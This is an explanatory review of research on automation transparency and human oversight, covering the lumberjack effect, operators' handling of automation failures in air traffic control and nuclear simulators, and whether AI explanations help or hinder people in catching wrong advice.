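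The researchers also checked whether the way an experiment displayed the automation's workings affected the trade-off. They found no relationship, but thought they had too little data to rule one out.

### Why people cope badly

In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) gives several reasons why operators respond poorly when automation fails. They look less often at a process that the automation has been handling well, so they may not notice the failure. If they do notice, they may not understand it, partly because people remember their own choices better than choices a machine made for them, and partly because the automation doesn't show what it is doing. Their manual skills may also have faded.

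One experiment he describes used a simulated NASA robotic arm. Participants steered the arm by hand, steered it along a guidance line, or let an autopilot follow the line. After several hours of practice and six trials in which everything worked, the system had the wrong coordinates on the seventh, so the line led into a table, and the hazard warning also failed.

The autopilot gave the best routine performance and the worst results on the seventh trial. The line alone gave a smaller benefit, but reduced performance only slightly when it was wrong.

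A designer could respond by automating less, but would then lose some of automation's benefit in routine operation. Wickens hopes transparency can avoid this loss by restoring the operator's understanding while the machine keeps doing the work. He calls this a possible "free lunch".

Whether it can depends on which of his reasons matters most. A display can show operators what the automation is doing, but it can't give them the memory of having made the decision themselves or keep them in practice. If those losses cause most of the harm, much of the harm will remain even with an excellent display.

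### Do professionals show the same pattern?

Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson, who study nuclear control rooms, doubt that the lumberjack effect applies to complex work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 experiments tested anyone other than students. They accept that the findings may help designers of simple systems, but see little support for the findings in experiments with professionals.

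Evidence on failures is especially limited. Eight of the nine experiments that measured performance after the automation failed used students. The ninth used en-route air traffic controllers and found no effect of the degree of automation.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then tested the idea with expert operators in a full-scope nuclear simulator. A computerised system helped crews run test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system at four degrees of automation, starting from manual. More automation did not worsen the crews' handling of a failure, and it improved their situation awareness.

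Wickens and colleagues reply that the fault was in the plant rather than the automation. A valve didn't close, but the procedure system kept working, and a working aid might well help a crew deal with a stuck valve. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the aid itself breaks down or gives bad advice. This is a strong objection, and it applies to any study that treats a plant fault as an automation failure.

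They also object that each condition had only eight crews and that the experiment did not measure routine performance. In the situation awareness test, operators had to identify which plant parameters were important, which they could do without knowing whether the valve was open. The operators' own ratings suggested that they felt more "out of the loop" as automation increased, though Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight.

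So the experiment doesn't refute the lumberjack effect, but its defenders have little evidence from professionals either. Wickens and colleagues themselves call its application to real work an open issue.

### Component automation and procedure automation

Skraaning and Jamieson also tested transparency directly, in three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019), they report that transparency helped in the first two experiments but not in the third.

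The first two experiments concerned automation that acts on individual components. For instance, an interlock might stop a pump from starting while a valve is shut, a controller might hold the water in a tank at a set level, and a protection might shut down an overheating machine. Operators who can't see this automation may not know why a pump hasn't responded to their command. Crews performed better when the displays made the automation visible.

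In the third experiment, an automated agent took control of the plant and carried out procedure steps. Separate displays showed the crew what the agent was doing, but the benefits did not recur. Skraaning and Jamieson therefore advise developers not to assume that transparency will help with automated agents just because it helps with components.

The difference might come from where the information appeared. Designers can show an interlock beside the pump it is blocking, where the operator is already looking, but a dedicated agent display is another place to look. If so, designers could probably fix the problem by showing the agent's current step beside the equipment it is operating.

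The crews may also have had less to learn from the display. A hidden interlock can surprise an operator, but licensed operators already know the plant's procedures, so they need no display to predict what an agent following those procedures will do. Christopher Miller's reconnaissance vehicle was similarly predictable to a supervisor who knew the plan. If this explanation is right, the display might still help when the agent departs from the procedure.

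A less encouraging possibility is that the crew's role had changed. An operator trying to start a pump needs to know that an interlock is blocking it, but an operator watching an agent has no immediate use for most of what the agent's display shows and may stop reading it. If so, moving the information would help much less than giving the operator some decisions to make.

These factors may all have changed together between the experiments, so the results can't separate their effects. The third result could also be a false negative, since full crews of licensed operators are hard to recruit and small experiments often miss real benefits.

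People can understand a highly automated agent when they have time to study it. In *Interface design for human-automation collaboration in highly automated ATC environments*, Vaiopoulos (2023) showed 15 active controllers from Maastricht a radar display with visual explanations of what automated agents were doing. The controllers could follow the agents' plans and reasoning, but the traffic scenarios were static, so they didn't have to keep up with an agent while aircraft moved. Their opinions of the interface also correlated with their attitudes toward new technology.

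### Bad advice and a view from the side

An air traffic controller's radar screen shows traffic from above and gives little sense of which aircraft are climbing towards others. If an aid recommends a climb to avoid one aircraft, the controller may not notice that the climb leads towards another.

In *Transparency and Conflict Resolution Automation Reliability in Air Traffic Control*, Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2017) tested novices and professional controllers with an aid whose advice was sometimes wrong. They also tested a vertical situation display, which shows the traffic from the side. Despite its errors, the aid improved performance and situation awareness across traffic loads, and so did the display.

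In a later paper, *Integration of conflict resolution automation and vertical situation display*, Trapsilawati, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied the first time the aid failed. They found that the aid improved conflict resolution by 13.7% and lowered workload by 46.4% compared with manual work. Performance fell at the first failure, and the vertical situation display offset the fall by 30%. That figure could mean 30 percentage points or 30% of the loss, and in the second case most of the loss would remain.

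Wickens combined the results of two of these experiments, with 48 people who had air traffic control experience. Half had the side view. They worked through several blocks of traffic with perfect advice before the aid sent one aircraft into the path of another. The people with the side view coped much better with this first failure, and they also did slightly better while the advice was right. This is the best evidence so far that showing operators more information can help them when automation fails without making their performance worse when it works.

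But the side view shows the traffic, including the aircraft that the aid has overlooked, rather than the aid's reasoning, so in Brown's terms it provides domain transparency. It also happened to suit the failure that the researchers chose. A text explaining why the aid preferred a climb might not have mentioned the overlooked aircraft.

### How much a failure matters on average

Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2017), in *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control*, concluded that an imperfect aid helps as long as its reliability stays above a threshold. Wickens puts the threshold at about 75% for aids that detect conflicts.

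Simple arithmetic gives a similar answer. Let *u* be the share of conflicts that controllers resolve unaided, *g* the share they resolve when the aid is right, and *f* the share they resolve when it is wrong. The aid improves the average when the share of wrong advice is below

(*g* − *u*) / (*g* − *f*)

Suppose *u* is 85%, *g* is 98% and *f* is 55%. The aid then helps if it is wrong less than about 30% of the time. If a side view raises *f* to 75%, the aid helps if it is wrong less than about 57% of the time. The next table uses the same invented figures.

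| How often the aid is wrong | Conflicts resolved with the aid alone | Conflicts resolved with the aid and side view |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of the time | 85.1% | 91.1% |
| Once in 6 | 90.8% | 94.2% |
| Once in 1,000 | 97.96% | 97.98% |

Over 100,000 conflicts, a very reliable aid would be wrong 100 times, and the side view would keep 20 pairs of aircraft from coming too close. This makes almost no difference to the average, which seems to favour showing less, but passengers would probably care more about those 20 pairs.

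### When the display has the same fault as the advice

A side view exposes an overlooked aircraft because the view's data are correct. It would help much less if the aid and the display relied on the same faulty data. Future air traffic aids will probably use both radar and the positions that aircraft broadcast through a system called ADS-B. *Ecological interface design* (Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues, 2017) cites studies in which the ADS-B and radar positions differed by up to 7.5 nautical miles.

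An error of that size would badly mislead anyone using a solution-space diagram. In the earlier example, aircraft A flies north and aircraft B, 40 miles to the north-east, flies west at the same speed, so they are on a collision course. If B's broadcast position lags 7.5 miles behind its real one, the diagram places B too far east. The part of that error at right angles to A's relative motion is 7.5 × sin 45°, or 5.3 miles, so the aid would calculate that the aircraft will pass 5.3 miles apart.

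| Instruction to A | Real closest approach (nautical miles) | Closest approach from the faulty data |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 5.3 |
| Turn 15° right | 5.2 | 0.7 |
| Turn 24° right | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| Turn 15° left | 5.2 | 11.2 |

The collision course looks legal, and both safe right turns look dangerous. An aid using these data would detect no conflict and give no advice. The controller's only clue would be that the no-go zone points about seven degrees to the right of B's radar symbol, which still shows B's true position.

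Borst and colleagues tested whether people could find this kind of error. Their 16 participants were students and staff at Delft who knew the diagram well but had never worked as controllers. They supervised an aid that carried out its advice after 30 seconds unless they rejected it. In the runs with a fault, one aircraft's data lagged by 7.5 miles, which made three of the four advisories wrong.

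All participants had the solution-space diagram. Half could also click on a no-go zone to highlight the aircraft that caused it, or point at an aircraft to highlight its zone. This made it easier to check whether each zone matched an aircraft on the radar, without adding any data.

In complex traffic, the people with these links were significantly better at identifying the faulty aircraft and explaining what was wrong. They also rejected more of the wrong advice, but the difference was not significant, and both groups accepted a lot of it.

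This was partly because of the simulator's design. Participants could steer an aircraft by hand only after the aid had given advice about it, so many accepted the advice just to get control and then did what they wanted. The "accept" button was also above the "reject" button. Only six of the 16 participants used the aid as the researchers had expected. Someone could therefore diagnose the fault correctly and still be counted as having accepted wrong advice.

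Other participants noticed that something was wrong but mistakenly thought the faulty aircraft was off to one side of its track, which would have made the advice inefficient but still safe. They accepted the advice, adjusted the course, and had to intervene again when the real problem appeared.

Participants who had the links also gave more instructions that changed only an aircraft's speed (39, compared with 24 in the other group), apparently because they could see more ways to solve a conflict. Borst and colleagues see a dilemma in this. A display that helps people judge a recommendation also shows them other solutions, so they may be less willing to follow the recommendation even when it is sound.

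Training might help people use such a display to find faults. Only three participants discovered the quickest method, which was to click on the no-go zones near the advised course to see which aircraft lit up. Two of them rejected most of the wrong advice. That is too few people to prove anything, but instructors could easily teach the method.

### Why short experiments struggle with rare failures

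Researchers staged all of the failures in these experiments, and in one case the aid itself never failed.

| Experiment | What failed | Did the degree of automation vary? | Did the display's transparency vary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic arm, described by Wickens | The coordinates behind the guidance | Yes | No |
| Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020 | A plant valve, while the aid kept working | Yes | No |
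| Trapsilawati and colleagues, 2021 | The aid's advice | Only between manual work and the aid | Yes |
| Borst and colleagues | The position data behind the advice | No | Yes |

None of these experiments compared failures of a more automated and a less automated system, each with and without a transparent display. Wickens said in 2021 that this experiment "remains to be done". Without it, nobody can tell whether operators need transparency more as automation increases. For example, a side view might help just as much when a simple conflict alert fails as when a more automated system does.

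The full experiment would be expensive, because each person can have only one first failure. After that, they expect another. With 24 people per display and a success rate of around 70%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two displays is about 26 percentage points. To find out whether transparency helps more at a high degree of automation than at a low one, researchers have to compare two such differences. The number of people they need in each of the four groups is roughly

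*n* = 7.85 × 4*p*(1 − *p*) / *δ*²

where *p* is the success rate and *δ* is the smallest gap between the two differences that they want an 80% chance of detecting. With *p* at 70% and *δ* at 20 points, *n* is about 165, or 660 people in all.

Waiting for failures to occur naturally would take even longer. If a controller sees one wrong advisory every 25 hours, collecting one from each of 48 controllers would take about 1,200 hours in total.

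Experimenters make automation fail more often than it would in real use, which also makes participants more suspicious. Borst and colleagues mixed in runs without advice to make failures seem rare, but they had already told participants to look out for position errors and shown them two in training. Real operators might check less carefully after months of good advice.

Accidents involve real failures, but they don't show how the same crew would have performed with a different display. Even so, *The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency* points out that researchers have paid little attention to crews' experience with automation in service. Regular simulator training might offer a better compromise. If instructors occasionally added a wrong advisory to an ordinary session, and many control centres pooled the results, researchers could see how hundreds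 of working controllers respond to a first automation failure.

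## Whether explanations make wrong advice more convincing

Explanations could make an aid's first failure harder to catch, because a display can give reasons for bad advice as easily as for good advice. The operator already has to doubt an aid that has always been right. An air traffic controller who hesitates over a wrong turn the aid recommends might follow it after reading that it takes one aircraft behind the other and leaves 6.6 miles between them. In the Australian vehicle experiments, seeing more of the aid's reasoning rarely helped people catch its mistakes. In some studies of AI explanations, people who saw reasons caught fewer mistakes than people who didn't.

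People may take an explanation as a sign of competence, whatever it contains. They may read it instead of looking at the traffic or the map, where they could see the mistake. Or checking the explanation may take so long that accepting the advice seems better.

These effects fit the rule from the case for showing less, that checking is worthwhile when *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*. An impressive explanation lowers the operator's estimate of *p*, the chance that the aid is wrong. A distracting one lowers *d*, the chance of catching the error, and a long one raises *c*, the time and effort of checking. But an explanation can also help by raising *d* and lowering *c*.

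### The convoy experiments

The convoy task mentioned in Bhaskara's review produced both results. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments with 60 people each. Participants guided three vehicles through a simulated city while watching camera feeds for threats. Over three half-hour missions, a software agent called RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes, six of them wrong. Messages from a commander confirmed hazards on the planned route or reported that they had cleared, so participants could choose correctly without the agent.

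A third of the participants saw only the suggestion. Another third also saw a reason, such as a possible roadside bomb. The rest saw the reason and how many hours ago the agent had received the report. In the first experiment, the map showed hazards only on the planned route. In the second, it also showed hazards on the alternative route, and the agent's reasons listed each hazard with a high, medium or low weight.

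| Hazards on the map | What the agent gave | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | Right suggestions rejected (of 12) | Correct decisions (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned route | Suggestion only | 3.25 | 0.85 | 14.1 |
| Planned route | Reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 15.7 |
| Planned route | Reason and age of report | 2.65 | 0.75 | 14.7 |
| Both routes | Suggestion only | 1.00 | 3.75 | 13.2 |
| Both routes | Reasons | 0.90 | 3.80 | 13.3 |
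| Both routes | Reasons and age of reports | 1.50 | 3.10 | 13.4 |

In the first experiment, showing people a simple reason cut the number of wrong suggestions they accepted by almost two-thirds, and they rejected hardly any more of the right ones. Adding the age of the report undid about 70% of that gain. People who saw only the reason made the best decisions but gave the agent the lowest trust ratings, though the difference was significant only when compared with people who also saw the report's age.

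Wright and colleagues never told participants how to use the age of a report, which probably added to the ambiguity they blame for their results. The experiment is therefore better evidence against showing unclear information than against showing a lot of it. The same team analyses eye movements in the convoy task in *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* (2017), and suggests that people given the most reasoning were probably overwhelmed rather than complacent. The workload ratings in the first experiment don't fit that explanation well, because people who saw the age of the report felt less time pressure and frustration than those who saw only the reason. Perhaps a precise number of hours just made the report look more official.

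In the second experiment, reasons made no significant difference. The fuller map, which showed extra hazards, seems to have mattered more. Without reasons, people accepted far fewer wrong suggestions than in the first experiment, but they also rejected more than four times as many right ones. *d′*, which measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, was about 1.4 with the simpler map and 1.5 with the fuller one, calculated from the group averages. So the extra hazards seem to have made people more suspicious of the agent without making them much better at judging it. The simple reason in the first experiment did improve their judgement, raising *d′* from about 1.4 to 2.2. These figures are rough, and the two experiments used different people.

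### Seeing inside a pricing model

AI researchers began testing similar questions with statistical models. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model. Some saw only its prediction, while others also saw the formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. In the first three experiments, the model used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions.

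In the first two experiments, people who could see the model's formula corrected its prediction for an unusual apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, less than people who couldn't. The formula showed that the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the predicted price, so the model's biggest weakness was easy to find, at least for someone looking for one. People with no model gave better estimates for a one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment than people who had a model.

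On ordinary apartments, seeing the two-fact formula did not lead people to follow the model more closely, though they would have done better by copying its predictions. People who saw the formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, but being able to do that evidently doesn't mean knowing when a model's predictions are bad.

In the third experiment, people priced every apartment themselves before they learned about the model, and seeing the formula no longer did harm. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations for the harm in the first two experiments. The numbers in the formula might have distracted people from the odd layout. Or, because people had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own price, those who could see the formula might have anchored on a high guess.

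The fourth experiment removed the guessing step, and the formula again made people worse at correcting the model, so anchoring on their own guesses can't be the whole explanation. Half of the participants also saw a red message saying the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the model more, and the formula no longer made a significant difference, which supports the distraction account. For one of the two odd apartments, though, the evidence that the formula had no effect was weak (*p* = 0.10), so the message may not have removed all of the harm.

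The researchers used the model's formula to design the apartments it would misprice. They had time to study the formula and were looking for a weakness, while participants were trying to estimate a price. Showing how an aid works might therefore help the engineers and instructors who prepare operators for its mistakes more than it helps operators in the middle of a decision.

Asking operators for their own answer first could also help, but it would use up most of the time the aid is meant to save. It would conflict, too, with the ARTIMATION and MAHALO guideline that an aid should give its advice before the operator decides.

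### When persuasion looks like better judgement

By 2020, many studies had found that explanations improved the accuracy of people working with AI. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues noticed that the AI in these studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake reviews, people scored 51% alone, the AI scored 87%, and people using the AI scored 75%. Anything that made people agree with that AI more often would have raised their score, even if it also made them miss more of its mistakes.

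Suppose a persuasive explanation raises the share of right advice people follow from 80% to 90%, and the share of wrong advice they follow from 50% to 80%. In a yes-or-no task, where rejecting wrong advice gives the right answer, the result depends on how good the AI is:

| AI's accuracy | Correct decisions without the explanation | Correct decisions with it | Mistakes caught without it | Mistakes caught with it |
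|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 77 of 100 | 83 of 100 | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 60% | 68 of 100 | 62 of 100 | 20 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

More generally, let *a* be the rise in the share of right advice followed and *b* the rise in the share of wrong advice followed. The explanation improves overall accuracy whenever the AI's accuracy is above

*b* / (*a* + *b*)

which is 75% in this example. An experimenter with a very accurate AI would therefore report that the explanation helped.

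Bansal and colleagues avoided this by using an AI about as accurate as the participants. In their main study, people judged whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some participants saw only its answer and confidence, and others also saw an explanation. In all, 1,626 people took part, with about 100 in each condition of the main study.

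On all three tasks, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their performance. For beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer. Explanations of the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate on the beer reviews and logic questions when it was wrong.

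Highlighting marks the parts of a review that support the AI's answer, and readers who skip the rest may miss evidence against it. Among participants who saw explanations and described how they had used the AI, about 9% said they used the highlights to read faster, and only 5% to check the AI's reasoning.

The researchers also tried highlighting evidence for the opposite answer when the AI was unsure. This made people agree less with its doubtful answers, but didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy.

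Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better than those who saw only the AI's confidence. Most people could judge those reviews correctly on their own, so the AI's mistakes were obvious. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right, and Bansal and colleagues think these mistakes taught them to rely on the AI less.

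### Pooled results up to 2024

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Neither explanations nor confidence ratings made a significant difference, and the researchers suggested that the field give them less attention.

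The analysis compared overall performance, so it can't show whether explanations led people to accept more wrong advice. The average effect could be close to zero even if explanations help when the AI is right and do harm when it is wrong, as Bansal and colleagues found.

Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggest that people are more likely to catch an AI's mistakes when they are better than the AI at the task. When people were better, the two together beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the two together fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues give examples from experiments that used the same interface for different tasks and sometimes described how accurate the AI was on that type of case. With bird photographs, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together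 69%.

Some researchers think people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to overrule the AI. If so, telling people where an AI is weak will help most when they can do that part of the work themselves. For example, a warning that an aid handles climbing traffic badly is much more useful to a controller who can find a safe solution for a climbing aircraft than to one who has lost that skill.

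### Evidence from 2026

Explanations look better in newer experiments with generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone present a second meta-analysis, covering 1,955 results from 420 papers. AI agents search for new studies, read them and extract the numbers, so the analysis can update automatically. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage.

People using generative AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, they did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and the AI alone. Unlike in 2024, the gain over people alone was significantly larger when the AI gave an explanation (*p* = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues treat this result as exploratory, because studies with explanations may also differ from the rest in other ways.

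One such difference could be the quality of the AI. They also found that people gained more when the AI was better than they were, which is when persuasion raises accuracy. The analysis includes both tasks in which people choose an answer and tasks in which they create something. For someone writing a report, an explanation may be much of the help they want. That would be a real benefit, but it is little evidence of whether a controller would notice a bad turn.

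The comparison also doesn't separate a language model's written reasoning from other explanations, or measure how often people accepted the model's mistakes. For the logic questions in an older study, Bansal and colleagues wrote a short argument for every possible answer, including the wrong ones. People who read an argument for the AI's wrong answer did worse. A fluent paragraph from a language model could mislead people in the same way, though people who can question the model might do better than those who can only read what it wrote.

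A theoretical paper from January 2026 tries to predict when explanations become too much. Margondai and Mouloua (2026), in *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, model a user's sense of control as a quantity that drifts up or down with random fluctuations. At information level *I*, the drift is

*μ*(*I*) = *μ*₀ − *βI* − *γI*²

where *μ*₀ is the rate at which the sense of control grows with no explanation, and *β* and *γ* set how quickly information wears it down. With *μ*₀ = 0.06 and *β* = *γ* = 0.01, the drift is zero at *I* = 2. Above that level, users gradually lose their sense of control, and below a certain point they stop using the AI. The best policy in the model is to give explanations while users feel in control and withhold them once they are tired or overloaded.

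The paper's results come from mathematics and computer simulations, with no new data from people. The simulations show what would follow if the equations were right, but can't test whether they describe real people. Margondai and Mouloua propose ways to test the equations, such as asking people to rate their sense of control every 30 seconds.

The convoy experiment fits their account poorly. They list falling acceptance of the AI's recommendations as a sign that a user is disengaging. But when Wright and colleagues added the age of the report, people accepted more wrong suggestions and did not reject more right ones. The theory is mainly about overloaded operators who switch the aid off, though those who defer to it are more dangerous.

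### Making errors cheap to find

A more hopeful account is that people accept bad advice because they decide that checking it isn't worth the effort. An explanation should therefore help when it makes checking easy enough to be worthwhile.

The checking rule shows how this could work. In the next table, an AI is wrong 10% of the time and the user loses 200 seconds to each unnoticed error. All the numbers are invented.

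| What the user sees | Chance of error, as the user judges it | Chance that checking finds it | Expected saving from checking | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 10% | 50% | 10 seconds | 15 seconds |
| A reason beside the fact it should match | 10% | 80% | 16 seconds | 5 seconds |
| A long, convincing argument | 4% | 50% | 4 seconds | 40 seconds |

Checking the advice is worthwhile for operators only when the display shows the reason for it next to the fact needed to check that reason. A long argument discourages checking because it takes longer to verify and makes an error seem less likely.

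Length is a particular problem for a language model's written reasoning. Suppose an answer has ten steps, each takes five seconds to check, and a wrong answer has one bad step, equally likely to be any of the ten. With the same 10% error rate and 200-second loss, checking one step takes five seconds but saves only two on average, so a busy user would reasonably check none of them. If half of all mistakes came from misreading one document, a five-second check of the relevant passage would save ten seconds on average. A link to that passage would therefore help more than a clearer account of the other nine steps.

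Most of the experiments fit this account reasonably well:

| Task | What a person had to do to find the error | Effect of the explanation on catching errors |
|---|---|---|
| Convoy, with a reason | Compare the reason with the commander's messages | Large improvement |
| Convoy, with a reason and its age | Also decide whether the report was too old | Not much better than no reason |
| Apartments | Notice the odd layout and see how it affected the price | Worse, unless a message pointed it out or people set their own prices first |
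| Beer reviews | Read beyond the highlighted words | Worse |
| Logic questions | Find the flaw in a plausible argument | Worse |
| Vehicles in the Australian experiments | Compare a graph with a map | No clear change |

The second convoy experiment fits too. Participants could already see the hazards on both routes, so the agent's reasons saved them little work.

In Loft and colleagues' experiment with the calculator, participants checked more when more money was at stake, which also supports the idea that people weigh whether checking is worth the effort.

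The vehicle experiments are the hardest to explain, because a missing storm symbol is about as easy to notice as an error can be. If Gegoff and colleagues are right that people look less closely at a usually reliable aid, that would fit the rule, since even a quick check seems pointless when errors are unlikely. But then making errors easy to find isn't enough if operators have no reason to look for them, as will usually be the case with a very reliable aid.

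The account is also too easy to apply after the fact. If an explanation helps, defenders of the account can say that it made checking easy, and if it doesn't, they can say that checking still took too much effort. To test the account, researchers would need to measure that effort beforehand. They could tell one group that the advice contains an error and time how long people take to find it with each display. They could then give the same displays to a second group without the warning, and see whether more people find the error with the displays on which the first group found it fastest.
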